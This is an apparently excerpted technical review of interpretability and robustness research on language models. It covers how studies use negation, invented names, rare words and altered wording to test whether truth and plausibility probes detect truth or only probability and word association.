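The success on the hardest pairs matters because the directions could have measured word association instead of plausibility. In the sentences used to calculate the directions, the inconceivable version often contained an unrelated word, as in baking a cake inside a sigh. A direction that measured only association would have chosen the microscope over the traveler.

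One simpler method, which used the main directions along which activations vary in Wikipedia text, also did well on these pairs. But it did worse on the teacher and laptop pairs, where sentence probability did well. Only the plausibility directions did well on both sets.

Lepori and colleagues also used the directions to predict what share of people would call an event possible. They give these examples for Gemma 2 9B, which had scored 17% on the guest-and-medication pairs.

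| Someone is about to … | People who said it was possible | Predicted from activations | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| clean a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

Sentence probability was nearly the same for a car as for a cloud. The researchers picked the examples as illustrations, but the predictions from activations were also closer to people's answers across the full sets.

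The directions appeared in a consistent order during the training of OLMo 2, a 7-billion-parameter model. The model first separated the inconceivable from everything else, then the probable from the impossible, then the probable from the improbable, and last the improbable from the impossible. Sentences that put lifeless things in living roles count as inconceivable, so the models seem to fail Michaelov and colleagues' test on a difference they learn early.

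These results are compatible, because a model can contain information about what is possible and still give a related word a higher probability. Similarly, the models in Zhou and colleagues' negation study could form a correct answer in earlier layers and lose it in later ones. The directions may also influence what models write. When Lepori and colleagues added the "impossible" direction to Gemma 2 2B's activations, its continuations of "Someone fed the child with a" changed from a spoon or a bottle of milk to a song or a snake. The evidence is preliminary, since they tried only two models on 30 sentence openings. The method also didn't always work. For example, a Llama model pushed towards the inconceivable still wrote about someone hitting a ball with a bat.

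### Asking instead of measuring probability

Most people use instruction-tuned models and ask them questions. Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, using three 7-billion-parameter models (Mistral, Falcon and MPT) with and without instruction tuning. The table shows Mistral's accuracy on the nanny-type pairs.

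| Method | Base model | After instruction tuning | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence probability | 82% | 73% | 50% |
| Choose the more plausible of two sentences | 63% | 84% | 50% |
| Say whether a sentence is plausible, given a definition | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Rate plausibility from 1 to 7 | 46% | 61% | 50% |
| Say whether each sentence is plausible, with both answers right | 14% | 46% | 25% |

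The same model's answers were either more accurate than its sentence probabilities or no better than chance, depending on the wording of the question. Falcon and MPT answered at chance with every wording, although their probabilities were right for 71% to 79% of these pairs. Poor answers therefore don't show that such a model lacks the information. All three models are weak by current standards. The two sentences in each pair also contain the same words, so the experiment can't show whether asking a question reduces the effect of related words.

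*STRIVE* (Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2026) tested much stronger models. It had them write and judge sets of four sentences that differ only in who does something. In one set, a goalie, a referee, a hockey player or a ballerina catches a soccer ball by hand on a soccer field. Eight psycholinguistics students also judged 120 of the sentences, and only GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with each other. The "somewhat implausible" events, such as the hockey player catching the ball, were the hardest to classify. The best model got 57% of them right, and the students also disagreed most about them.

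This test can't separate plausibility from association either, because it defines plausibility partly by association. The instructions count a person as "somewhat implausible" only if they share at least two things with the typical person, such as their tools, setting or movements. A person with less overlap counts as "clearly implausible". The hockey player ranks above the ballerina partly because hockey is closer to soccer, so a model that relied on related words would tend to get the order right. All four events are also possible.

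*When Language Describes the Impossible* (Lee, 2026) does include impossible statements, but they are impossible for logical reasons. One describes a figure that is both a perfect square and a perfect circle. An instruction-tuned Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters had to label 85 short texts as coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined, and it chose the right label for 55.3% of them. It labelled 58 of the texts as paradoxical. Of the 17 coherent texts, such as "A square is drawn inside a circle", it labelled only 7 correctly and 8 as paradoxical.

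A probe of the model's activations separated coherent from incoherent texts with a balanced accuracy of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. Classifiers that used only the words or letters of the texts reached at most 0.52, so word choice alone doesn't explain the result. As in the study by Lepori and colleagues, the activations contained information that the model's output didn't reflect. The study is small, though, since its 85 texts are variations on 17 cases.

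There doesn't seem to be a published test in which instruction-trained models are asked whether an explorer can give a car a parking ticket and whether a brake can. Such a test should score the two answers separately. Current chatbots would probably answer that a brake can't, but they might also answer that an explorer can't, since GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash often reject unfamiliar true statements.

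## True statements that a model finds improbable

True statements are usually more probable than false ones, so a truth probe may detect probable text, or just associated words, instead of truth. Such a probe would do well on any test where the true statements are the more probable ones. But it would fail where a truth probe is most useful, such as on a popular misconception, which is probable but false.

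To tell the two apart, researchers need true statements that a model finds improbable. Inserting "not" into simple facts produces them in large numbers.

### Reversing the link between truth and probability

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, built sets of true and false statements and tested them on LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They chose simple facts that the models were very likely to have learned. One set used the template "The city of … is in …", with one correct and one incorrect country for each city. Another set contained the negations of these statements.

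| Statement | Truth | Probability | Are the two names associated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city of Paris is in France | true | high | yes |
| The city of Paris is in Japan | false | low | no |
| The city of Paris is not in France | false | high | yes |
| The city of Paris is not in Japan | true | low | no |

For the plain city statements, truth correlated at 0.85 with the log probability that the 70-billion-parameter model gave them. For the negated ones, the correlation was −0.63. The reversal was stronger for translations, such as "The Spanish word 'carne' means 'meat'", with correlations of 0.95 for plain statements and −0.89 for negated ones.

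The correlation reverses because the model ranked France above every other country after "The city of Paris is not in". A model could produce this ranking even if it took the "not" into account, because France is the only country that makes the sentence false and the many true endings share the remaining probability. Suppose a model gives France a probability of 0.1 and divides 0.9 equally among 180 other countries. Each of them gets 0.005, so France is 20 times as probable as Japan, even though true endings have nine-tenths of the probability.

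The reversal works as a control because truth and probability predict opposite results. A probe that detects truth should do well on both plain and negated statements, while one that detects probability or word association should do well on the plain statements and score below 50% on the negated ones. Word association leads to this result because "Paris" and "France" are as closely associated with "not" between them as without it. The translations are the stricter test, because truth and probability still agree for many negated city statements despite the correlation of −0.63.

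### Probes trained on probable text

Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to distinguish probable text from improbable text. They had an earlier LLaMA model write passages of up to 100 tokens, then ended each with either the token the model ranked first or the one it ranked 100th. A probe that separates the two kinds of ending has learned about probability without learning anything about truth.

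To decide where in the network to read the activations, they gave a model two labelled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They replaced its activations, one place at a time, with those from the same prompt about Toronto, and measured how far the answer moved towards "TRUE". Apart from those at the city name and the end of the prompt, the replacements had the most effect at the last word of the statement and the full stop after it, so the probes used the activations at the full stop. The simplest probe was made by subtracting one average from another, as Lepori and colleagues did for their plausibility directions.

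The probes trained on probable text did well on the plain translations, where truth and probability nearly coincide, but did worse than guessing on sets where the two are opposed. Probes trained on both plain and negated city statements generalised better than those trained on plain ones alone, mainly because they did better on negated translations. Marks and Tegmark concluded that the models' activations contain information about truth beyond how plausible a text is. The results on negated translations are good evidence for this, because a probe that only detected probability would have got most of them wrong.

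In the two larger models, probes trained on number comparisons, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", also classified more than 95% of the plain translations correctly. Like the lighthouse and the violin, the two numbers can appear in either order, so word association can't help a probe tell true comparisons from false ones. But the probes could still have learned to detect probability. A model that knows which number is larger likely assigns higher probability to true comparisons, and such a probe would also do well on the plain translations.

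### Making a model accept false statements

A probe can find information that the model itself doesn't use. Marks and Tegmark therefore added each probe's direction to the activations while a model judged false translations, to see whether it would call them true. For true translations, they subtracted the direction. They measured the result by the difference D between the probability of the answer "TRUE" and that of "FALSE":

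effect = (D for false statements after the change − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

Suppose D is normally −0.8 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones, and adding the direction raises the false ones to 0.56. The effect is then (0.56 + 0.8) / 1.6 = 0.85. An effect of 0 means the change did nothing, and 1 means the model accepted false statements as confidently as it normally accepts true ones. The table shows the effects for the subtraction probes.

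| Training data for the probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain city statements | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Plain and negated city statements | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Probable and improbable text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

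The last row is a problem for the claim that these directions represent truth. The direction for probable text made the 70-billion-parameter model accept false statements more readily than the direction from plain city statements did. Marks and Tegmark suggest this may be because they tested the interventions on plain translations, where truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95. On such statements, pushing a model towards "probable" is almost the same as pushing it towards "true". Repeating the experiment on negated translations would separate truth from probability much better.

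The results for true statements are harder to explain by probability alone. In the 70-billion-parameter model, subtracting the direction for probable text had an effect of only 0.27, compared with at least 0.89 for the other directions. The effect also depended heavily on how the direction was found. When Marks and Tegmark instead trained a standard classifier (logistic regression) on the plain city statements, its direction had effects of only 0.13 and 0.19 in the 13-billion-parameter model, although it classified the translations about as accurately. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that a probe has found what the model uses to answer.

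### Why probes fail on "not"

Marks and Tegmark included negated statements partly because of an objection in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023). Azaria and Mitchell had trained probes on true and false statements about topics such as animals, inventions and companies, and the probes also worked on topics they hadn't been trained on. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt these probes for a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model and tested them on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives the range of accuracy across three layers.

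| Topic | Plain statements | Negated, after training on plain statements only | Negated, after training that included negations on the other topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

About half of the negated statements were true, so most of the scores in the middle column are worse than guessing. The probes in the last column had also been trained on the plain version of every negated statement in their test, but still did little better than chance. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned some other feature that correlates with truth in the training statements but not in slightly different ones.

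Marks and Tegmark describe what such a feature could be. A model might represent both truth and "close association", meaning whether two things such as Beijing and China belong together. A simple calculation shows how this would mislead a probe. Give each true statement a truth value of 1 and each false one −1. Let the association value be 2 when the names belong together and −2 when they don't. In plain statements the two values always have the same sign, so subtracting the averages gives a probe that adds them up, with association counting double:

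score = truth + 2 × association

"Paris is in France" scores 1 + 2 × 2 = 5, and the probe correctly labels it true. "Paris is not in Japan" is also true, but it scores 1 + 2 × (−2) = −3, so the probe labels it false. The probe gets every negated statement wrong, even though the model represents their truth perfectly. If the probe's training data contains equal numbers of plain and negated statements, the association values cancel out in the averages, leaving only the truth values.

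The LLaMA-2 activations fit this account fairly well. In the early layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction from false to true for negated city statements was opposite to the one for plain statements. The two directions were at right angles in later layers and lined up in layers after that. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the early layers compute something like close association and the later ones a more abstract feature closer to truth.

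*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) starts from the failure on negation. The paper reports that, in models from the LLaMA and Gemma families, one direction separates true from false affirmative statements and another separates true from false negated statements, and that both directions lie in the same two-dimensional space. A probe trained only on affirmative statements is therefore likely to fail on negated ones, even if the model represents the truth of both.

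These results counter the claim that failure on "not" shows there is no truth signal. They don't settle Levinstein and Herrmann's broader worry that any set of labelled statements may contain another feature that correlates with truth. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their simple, uncontroversial statements can't distinguish "true" from "commonly believed". The problem is still open. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) notes that its truth probes "may track coherence or likelihood" instead of belief.

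### Statements about things that don't exist

A probe that can only label statements true or false has no suitable label for a statement the model has no information about. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested this with invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". These statements are an extreme case of unusual test sentences because the names should have no word associations. They mixed them with true and false statements about real cities, medicines and word meanings, half of them negated, and tested 16 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

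They tried three kinds of two-way probe, including Marks and Tegmark's subtraction method, and added a statistical procedure that let each probe answer "neither" when the evidence didn't point to exactly one label. The probes still often labelled statements about invented things as true or false with high confidence. When asked directly, the models tended to give one answer too often. Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, for example, overused "false", much as GPT-5.2 did with unfamiliar claims about grammar.

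Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad then trained a three-way probe that uses every token of a statement instead of only the last. It did better than the two-way probes, including on topics it hadn't been trained on. Its direction for "true" was not the exact opposite of its direction for "false". A low truth score can therefore mean that the model contains evidence against the statement or no evidence either way. Researchers who test improbable truths need to distinguish these cases, because a model may not have learned a rarely stated fact.

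The third category may be less meaningful than it seems, because made-up words such as "greging" look odd, and a probe could learn to recognise odd-looking words instead of gaps in what the model has learned. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that models may treat their invented names differently from real facts the models haven't learned.

### Where a truth signal could come from

Since models learn by predicting text, it isn't obvious why they would represent truth separately from probability. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* offers one explanation, based on the tendency of false statements to appear together. The researchers call this "co-occurrence", by which they mean the co-occurrence of whole statements rather than words.

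The researchers built a small artificial version of this situation. Each training text contained two facts about different subjects, and either both facts were correct or both were random. If a share ρ of the texts are correct, knowing which kind of text it is reading saves the model up to

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

bits when it predicts the second fact. This is 1 bit when half the texts are correct and only about 0.08 bits when 99% are. Even at 99%, a small model learned to separate correct texts from random ones. It memorised the facts within about 1,000 training batches, but the separation appeared only after about 7,500.

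In this model, the truth signal comes from comparing the answer the network expects for a subject with the answer that appears. But the expected answer is the one that was most frequent in training, so truth and probability are the same thing here. The texts also never contain "not". The experiment explains how a model could learn to detect that a statement contradicts what it has learned, but it can't show that the signal in large models reflects more than probability.

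Llama 3 8B behaved as the theory predicts. The probability it assigned to the right answer was about 4.5 times lower when the preceding sentences were false than when they were true. When the researchers pushed its activations in the direction of "true", this probability tended to rise.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, asked whether models learn to assign higher probability to correct answers than to wrong ones when their training text contains equal numbers of both. He trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with an error. The usual test compares the probability of the correct solution with that of one wrong solution, and a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution the higher probability 87% of the time.

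Most of this apparent preference came from the same arithmetic that makes "Paris is not in Japan" improbable. Each problem had about 12 possible errors on average. A model that gives half its probability to the correct solution and spreads the other half over 12 errors gives each error only about 0.04. The correct solution then wins every comparison, although the model has no preference for it. Krestnikov therefore added up all the possible errors:

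share = p(correct) / [p(correct) + sum of p(each possible error)]

By this measure, correct solutions had a 59% share, where 50% means no preference. Three smaller models showed no preference. When the errors followed one consistent false rule instead of being random, the share was about 49%. The result was similar for Wikipedia paragraphs in which a fixed set of swaps turned every "France" into "Japan" and every "Paris" into "Tokyo". Models trained on equal amounts of original and altered text preferred the original paragraph in 46–49% of pairs.

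The title refers to the idea that truth wins because a model can compress it into a shorter description than a set of unrelated errors. Krestnikov has withdrawn the main evidence for this from the paper's first version because it relied on the flawed comparisons. The remaining results suggest that training on text can weaken unpredictable errors but usually not consistent ones. The exception was one type of consistent error, where the correct solutions had a share of about 56%. If this also holds for large models, a truth probe may partly detect what the training text consistently supports. Negated facts can't be used to test for that, because text about Paris also supports the claim that it isn't in Japan, even though hardly anyone writes it.

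### Answers that don't match the activations

Developers turn a base model into a chatbot through post-training, which includes instruction tuning. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions by having them answer "True" or "False" to 748 pairs of Marks and Tegmark's negated city statements. Probes separated the true statements from the false ones almost perfectly in every model, but the base models' own answers often didn't. The table gives Laubrock's scores for the answers, converted to AUC.

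| Model | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On negated statements, the Apertus base model tended to favour "True" more for false statements than for true ones, as it would if it relied on word association and ignored "not". Laubrock looked for the cause with a probe trained on plain city statements. When tested on the negated statements, the probe had an AUC of 0.16 in the Apertus base model and 0.18 in the OLMo 2 base model. So in both models, the direction that separated true from false plain statements mostly reflected whether the city and country belong together. After the first stage of post-training, the same method gave AUCs of 0.98 for Apertus and 0.69 for OLMo 2. Laubrock didn't check whether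 the base models' answers followed this direction on individual statements.

The near-perfect probe scores don't quite support Laubrock's view that the base models had already combined the fact with the negation and merely failed to use the result. The probes were trained only on negated statements, which are true exactly when the names don't belong together. A probe could therefore get a perfect score by detecting whether the names are associated and reversing the answer. The Apertus model may have had the truth of "Paris is not in Japan" available before post-training, or it may have had only the association, and post-training then taught it to take "not" into account.

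Post-training seems to help most with tasks that resemble its examples. OLMo 2's training data contained 2,685 requests to judge statements as true or false. Laubrock found none that asked whether a person or an AI had written a text, and on that task post-training made the models' answers worse on average. On plain statements about a wide range of facts, it changed most models' answers only slightly, probably because the models were limited mainly by what they knew. The improvement on negated statements therefore shows how poorly a base model's answers can reflect what it has learned. The Gemma base models are weaker evidence for this because they gave most of their probability to words other than "True" and "False".

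### What negation costs

Negation makes a true statement improbable, but it also adds a logical step. To judge "Paris is not in Japan", a model has to retrieve where Paris is and then reverse the answer it would give for "Paris is in Japan". Zhou and colleagues traced a similar step inside two models as they completed negated sentences. The models first carried information about "not" to the word it applies to, then built a representation of the whole phrase, so that "not gas", for example, favoured "solid". Any of these stages can fail even if the model has stored the fact, and this was already a weakness of negated prompts in tests of early models. A test should therefore also include the same facts without negation, and ideally other negated statements that check whether the model handles "not" correctly.

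The word "not" can also become a cue. A model can label every statement containing "not" as true if only the test's improbable truths contain it, or as false if the writers made all the false statements by adding it. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier datasets for judging whether one sentence follows from another, in which other researchers found that negation words correlated with the correct labels. Test writers can remove this cue by including equal numbers of true and false statements, both among those with "not" and among those without it.

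Even then, a program could look up whether two names are associated, answer "true" if they are, and reverse its answer whenever it sees "not". It would judge all four statements about Paris correctly without knowing where Paris is. Negated statements can therefore reveal a model that relies on association alone, but not one that also applies a simple rule for "not". Reversible statements, such as the number comparisons, are harder to judge correctly this way.

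Some researchers vary the wording of negations to make such rules less useful. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) used language models to write several false versions of each fact, so that "Water is composed of hydrogen and oxygen" became "Water contains no hydrogen atoms" or "Water is composed of nitrogen and carbon". The last of these has no negation word, but its words are less closely associated than those of the true statement, so a probe that detects association instead of truth would classify both correctly.

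## Familiar facts in unfamiliar wording

Negation makes a true statement improbable by changing what it claims. Typos, rare synonyms and odd word order can make a statement just as unexpected without changing its meaning. If a model judges "Paris is in France" correctly but often fails on "In France, Paris is", the wording caused the errors, because the fact is the same. Researchers who use odd sentences to block word association have to allow for this effect, or they may take a drop in accuracy as proof that the model relied on the shortcut when it only had trouble with the wording.

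### Five ways to disguise a statement

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can still separate true from false statements when the wording changes. They used ten open models from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The simplest statements, about topics such as cities and animals, came from a collection by Azaria and Mitchell. The rest paired a question with a right or wrong answer and came from TruthfulQA, OpenBookQA (science questions) and MMLU (exam questions in subjects such as anatomy and law).

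The researchers altered the statements in five ways:

- typos, with one to five random changes to the letters
- stray punctuation marks, inserted every 5 to 25 characters
- inverted word order, in the style of the film character Yoda
- negation, which also turns true statements into false ones and the reverse
- machine translation into French or Spanish

They then tested three ways of telling from the model whether a statement was true. Two used probes that read the activations at the end of the statement, one a simple linear formula and the other a small neural network. The third used the model's own answer. After six worked examples, the model chose between A for "correct" and B for "incorrect", and its score was p(A) / [p(A) + p(B)].

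Haller and colleagues trained new probes for each altered version of the statements, over 2,000 in all. This avoids the weakness of Levinstein and Herrmann's test, in which probes trained on plain statements failed on negated ones. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, found a similar failure when a probe trained on the original questions was tested on paraphrases, though that probe separated two versions of a model rather than true from false statements. When a probe fails on the kind of text it was trained on, the information is either missing from those activations or present in a form the probe can't detect.

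A typo and a translation are hard to compare directly, so the researchers placed every version on one scale, its average perplexity. They checked this scale with an OLMo model by counting how often each six-token sequence in a statement occurs in its training text. If a statement has m such sequences with counts c₁ to cₘ, its familiarity is

familiarity = log [ (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₘ) / m ]

A statement whose three sequences occur 0, 2 and 40 times has an average of 14, nearly all of it from one common phrase. Across 12 versions of the simple statements, familiarity and perplexity correlated at −0.69, so perplexity is a reasonable but rough guide to how unfamiliar a wording is.

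### How fast accuracy fell

On the original simple statements, all three methods had an AUC of at least 0.96 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. The AUC fell as perplexity rose. Haller and colleagues summarised each decline as the slope of a straight line, so a more negative slope means a faster fall. The table gives the slopes for the neural-network probe and for the models' own answers.

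| Model | Simple statements, probe | Simple statements, answers | MMLU, probe | MMLU, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.07 | −0.08 | 0.29 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.17 | −0.19 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.71 | −0.12 | −0.47 | −0.13 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.45 | −0.71 | −1.30 | −1.76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −0.64 | −1.76 | −1.95 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −0.37 | −5.30 | −0.92 |
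| OLMo 7B (base) | −1.45 | −0.07 | −0.40 | −0.14 |
| OLMo 7B | −1.37 | −0.54 | −0.49 | −0.53 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.68 | −0.70 | −1.66 | −1.46 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −0.62 | −0.70 | −1.20 | −1.08 |

Most of the slopes are clearly negative, but the paper's claim that truth becomes harder to detect regardless of the model is too strong. The AUC of the two Gemma models barely fell on the simple statements, and their slopes on MMLU were slightly positive, though mostly within the margin of error. A slope can also be flat because the model's AUC was already low. The smallest Llama model started with an AUC of only 0.59 on the simple statements, so Haller and colleagues left it out of their comparison of model sizes.

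The size of the slopes is hard to interpret. The paper calls them standardised, but an ordinary standardised slope with a single predictor can't be steeper than −1, and several of these are. They are more useful for comparing methods within one model. On the simple statements, the probe's slope in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model was about four times as steep as the slope for the model's own answers. The answers come from the same network, so some of the information the probe lost must still have been available to the model.

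Poor results on MMLU could be due to missing facts, so the researchers repeated the test on only the questions that Llama 3.1 8B had answered correctly in the usual multiple-choice format. The AUC was higher on these questions but fell at least as fast. The slope was −0.67 for both the probe and the model's answers, compared with −0.53 for the probe and −0.59 for the answers on all questions. Some of the correct answers must have been lucky guesses, since each question had four options. In anatomy, the model scored 68%. If it guessed whenever it didn't know, it would have known 57% of the answers and guessed another 11% correctly, so about one in six of its correct answers would be luck. That much luck doesn't seem enough to explain a decline as steep as the one for all questions.

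The decline also varied by subject and was not consistently smaller for familiar ones. High school history had some of the steepest declines, with slopes of about −2, although its original wording was more predictable to the model than that of most subjects. Length may have caused some of the difference, because the history items include long passages and are roughly 15 times as long as those on world religions. Electrical engineering looked robust, with a slope of −0.20, but its AUC started at only 0.64, which left less room to decline.

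### Translation and negation

For typos, stray punctuation and inverted word order, AUC fell roughly in proportion to the rise in perplexity. Translation hardly changed perplexity but reduced AUC more than this pattern would predict. Evidently, a model can assign low perplexity to a French sentence and still separate true from false less well than in English. Liu and colleagues' finding that OLMo recalls different facts in different languages supports this, though errors in the machine translation could also have contributed to the drop in AUC.

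Negation did not change perplexity or the AUC of the two probes. Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' representations of truth are robust to negation and that earlier probes failed because of how researchers trained them. This doesn't quite follow, because these probes, like Laubrock's, may only have detected word association and reversed the answer when a sentence was negated. The models' own answers got worse with negation, though.

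Inverting the word order leaves the association cue intact, so any loss of accuracy must have another cause. A typo such as "Frnace" for "France" can remove almost all of the word's associations, but it also hides the name the model needs to recall the fact. A loss of accuracy then doesn't show whether the model was relying on word association or on knowledge of the fact.

Haller and colleagues acknowledge that some of their changes to the statements are artificial. For example, people rarely put a comma after every fifth character. They suggest that rewriting the statements in less common language would be more natural, but they found this hard to automate without changing the meaning.

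### Rare words in 67 grammatical contrasts

*FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) makes that kind of change to test grammar instead of facts. It builds on BLiMP, a standard test of 67 kinds of grammatical contrast. Each item is a minimal pair, such as "Victoria finds this book" and "Victoria finds these book", and a model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. White and Arase generated 1,000 new pairs for each contrast at each of three levels of word frequency. The common words occur about 3,000 to 300,000 times per billion words of text, and the rarest about 16 to 160 times.

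From the most to the least frequent vocabulary, the average probability per word fell by a factor of about 13. But both sentences in a pair became less probable, so the models usually still gave the grammatical one a higher probability. Across seven base models with up to 72 billion parameters, accuracy was only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points lower with very rare words than with common ones.

White and Arase also checked how often related words in each sentence, such as a verb and its object, appear together in a large collection of American English. The table compares these frequencies with the models' average accuracy and with the judgements of three native speakers, who saw a sample of the pairs. The last two columns cover eight contrasts on which the models' accuracy had declined.

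| Words | Word pairs never found together | Models correct | People correct, when they decided | People who couldn't decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original BLiMP | 9.3% | 79.7% | 99.0% | 14.7% |
| Common | 17.7% | 77.5% | 97.7% | 15.6% |
| Rare | 71.3% | 76.9% | 91.5% | 21.4% |
| Very rare | 86.3% | 76.0% | 87.7% | 32.5% |

Nearly all the familiar word pairs disappeared, and the models lost less than four points. This means models can't be relying much on having seen the particular words together to get grammar right. We can't assume the same for facts, because a model can choose "this book" over "these book" using a rule that applies to thousands of nouns, but it can't use a rule to work out which country Paris is in.

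The average change is small because large gains and losses offset each other. White and Arase also asked the models whether each sentence was grammatically acceptable and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". With this method, accuracy fell by an average of 17.9 points on a contrast that includes pairs like "Every songster imagines a bhikkhuni edifies herself" and the same sentence with the two people swapped. To choose correctly, a reader has to know that a bhikkhuni is a Buddhist nun and therefore a woman. Accuracy fell by up to about 15 points on contrasts that depend on whether a verb can take an object. All these cases require knowledge about a particular word, which the model has had fewer chances to learn.

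Accuracy rose on some other contrasts, by up to 7.3 points. White and Arase suggest that rare words can remove a misleading association. In "This lieutenant who had shoved most sergeants has incorporated some takeovers", the familiar sequence "sergeants have" favours the wrong verb form. Replacing "lieutenant" and "sergeants" with very rare nouns removes that familiar sequence. When White and Arase compared sentence probabilities, accuracy on one contrast of this type rose by 9.1 points.

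People had trouble with the rare words too. On the eight contrasts in the table, they judged the rarest sentences correctly only about 59% of the time, counting undecided responses as incorrect. More than half of the undecided responses were due to unknown words. When White and Arase kept only the items that at least two of the three people had judged as intended, the models' decline on these contrasts shrank from 6.7 to 4.2 points. Flawed test items therefore explain some, but not all, of the apparent loss of grammatical ability. Rare words also break into more tokens, but the decline remained after White and Arase matched sentences by token count.

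### The same question in rarer words

Rare words have hurt performance more in tests that require more than grammar. In *Adam's Law*, Lu, Z.L. and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite questions in simpler and in more complex words, then compared the versions with the most and least common vocabulary. For the maths problems, they kept only versions that three annotators agreed had the same meaning.

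| Model | Everyday knowledge, rare words | Everyday knowledge, common words | School maths, rare words | School maths, common words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.5% | 69.7% | 60.7% | 68.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70.4% | 72.4% | 63.6% | 71.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.3% | 77.0% | 80.5% | 88.8% |

On the 575 questions about everyday knowledge, the difference is only 10 to 13 questions per model. The loss in maths is about four times as large, even though a maths problem supplies the facts needed to solve it. Rare wording must therefore make the problems harder to work through, perhaps because one misread word can spoil a calculation. The sentences in the rare versions were also somewhat more complex, so vocabulary may not be the only cause.

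More capable models still lose accuracy when the wording changes. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) changed the wording of six multiple-choice tests without changing the meaning. Word-level changes included adding typos and deleting small words like "the". The most harmful of these lowered accuracy by an average of 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 points for GPT-5, which was set to do very little reasoning. The most harmful type of paraphrase lowered it by 0.4 and 5.7 points. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have made some questions easier by putting them into more standard language. Step-by-step reasoning raised Claude's accuracy but barely reduced its sensitivity to wording. In a test of three word-level changes, its average loss was 2.79 points without reasoning and 2.38 with it.

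A deliberate search can find paraphrases that cause more errors. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) describes a program that learned to reword factual questions so that the meaning stayed the same but a small model changed its answer. The rewordings also led larger models to get questions wrong that they had previously answered correctly. Stronger models made fewer errors on any single paraphrase but still failed in the worst case. The worst-case failure rate can be high even when the failure rate on each paraphrase is low. If a model has a 5% chance of failing on each of ten paraphrases, and the failures are independent, it has about a 40% chance of failing on at least one.

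### Ciphers and improbable answers

Before these experiments, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued in *Embers of Autoregression* that improbable text itself causes errors. They reasoned that a model trained to predict likely text should do better when the right answer is likely text, even on a task where a fixed rule determines the answer.

One task was to decode a cipher that moves every letter a fixed number of places through the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable one. When reversing the order of a list of words, its accuracy was 97% for probable answers and 53% for improbable ones. Accuracy also depended on how common the task was. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" when the cipher used a shift of 13 places, which is popular on the internet. When the same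 sentence was encoded with a shift of 12, GPT-4 produced a fluent but incorrect sentence about not being prepared for the apocalypse.

The prompt included the rule in these tasks, so a missing fact about the world can't explain the errors. Improbable input also lowered accuracy, but less than improbable output did. GPT-4 correctly encoded 21% of probable sentences in the cipher and 11% of improbable ones. In a true-or-false test, the odd wording is all in the input and the answer is a single common word, so we expect odd wording to lower accuracy less than it would in a test where the model has to write an odd sentence itself.

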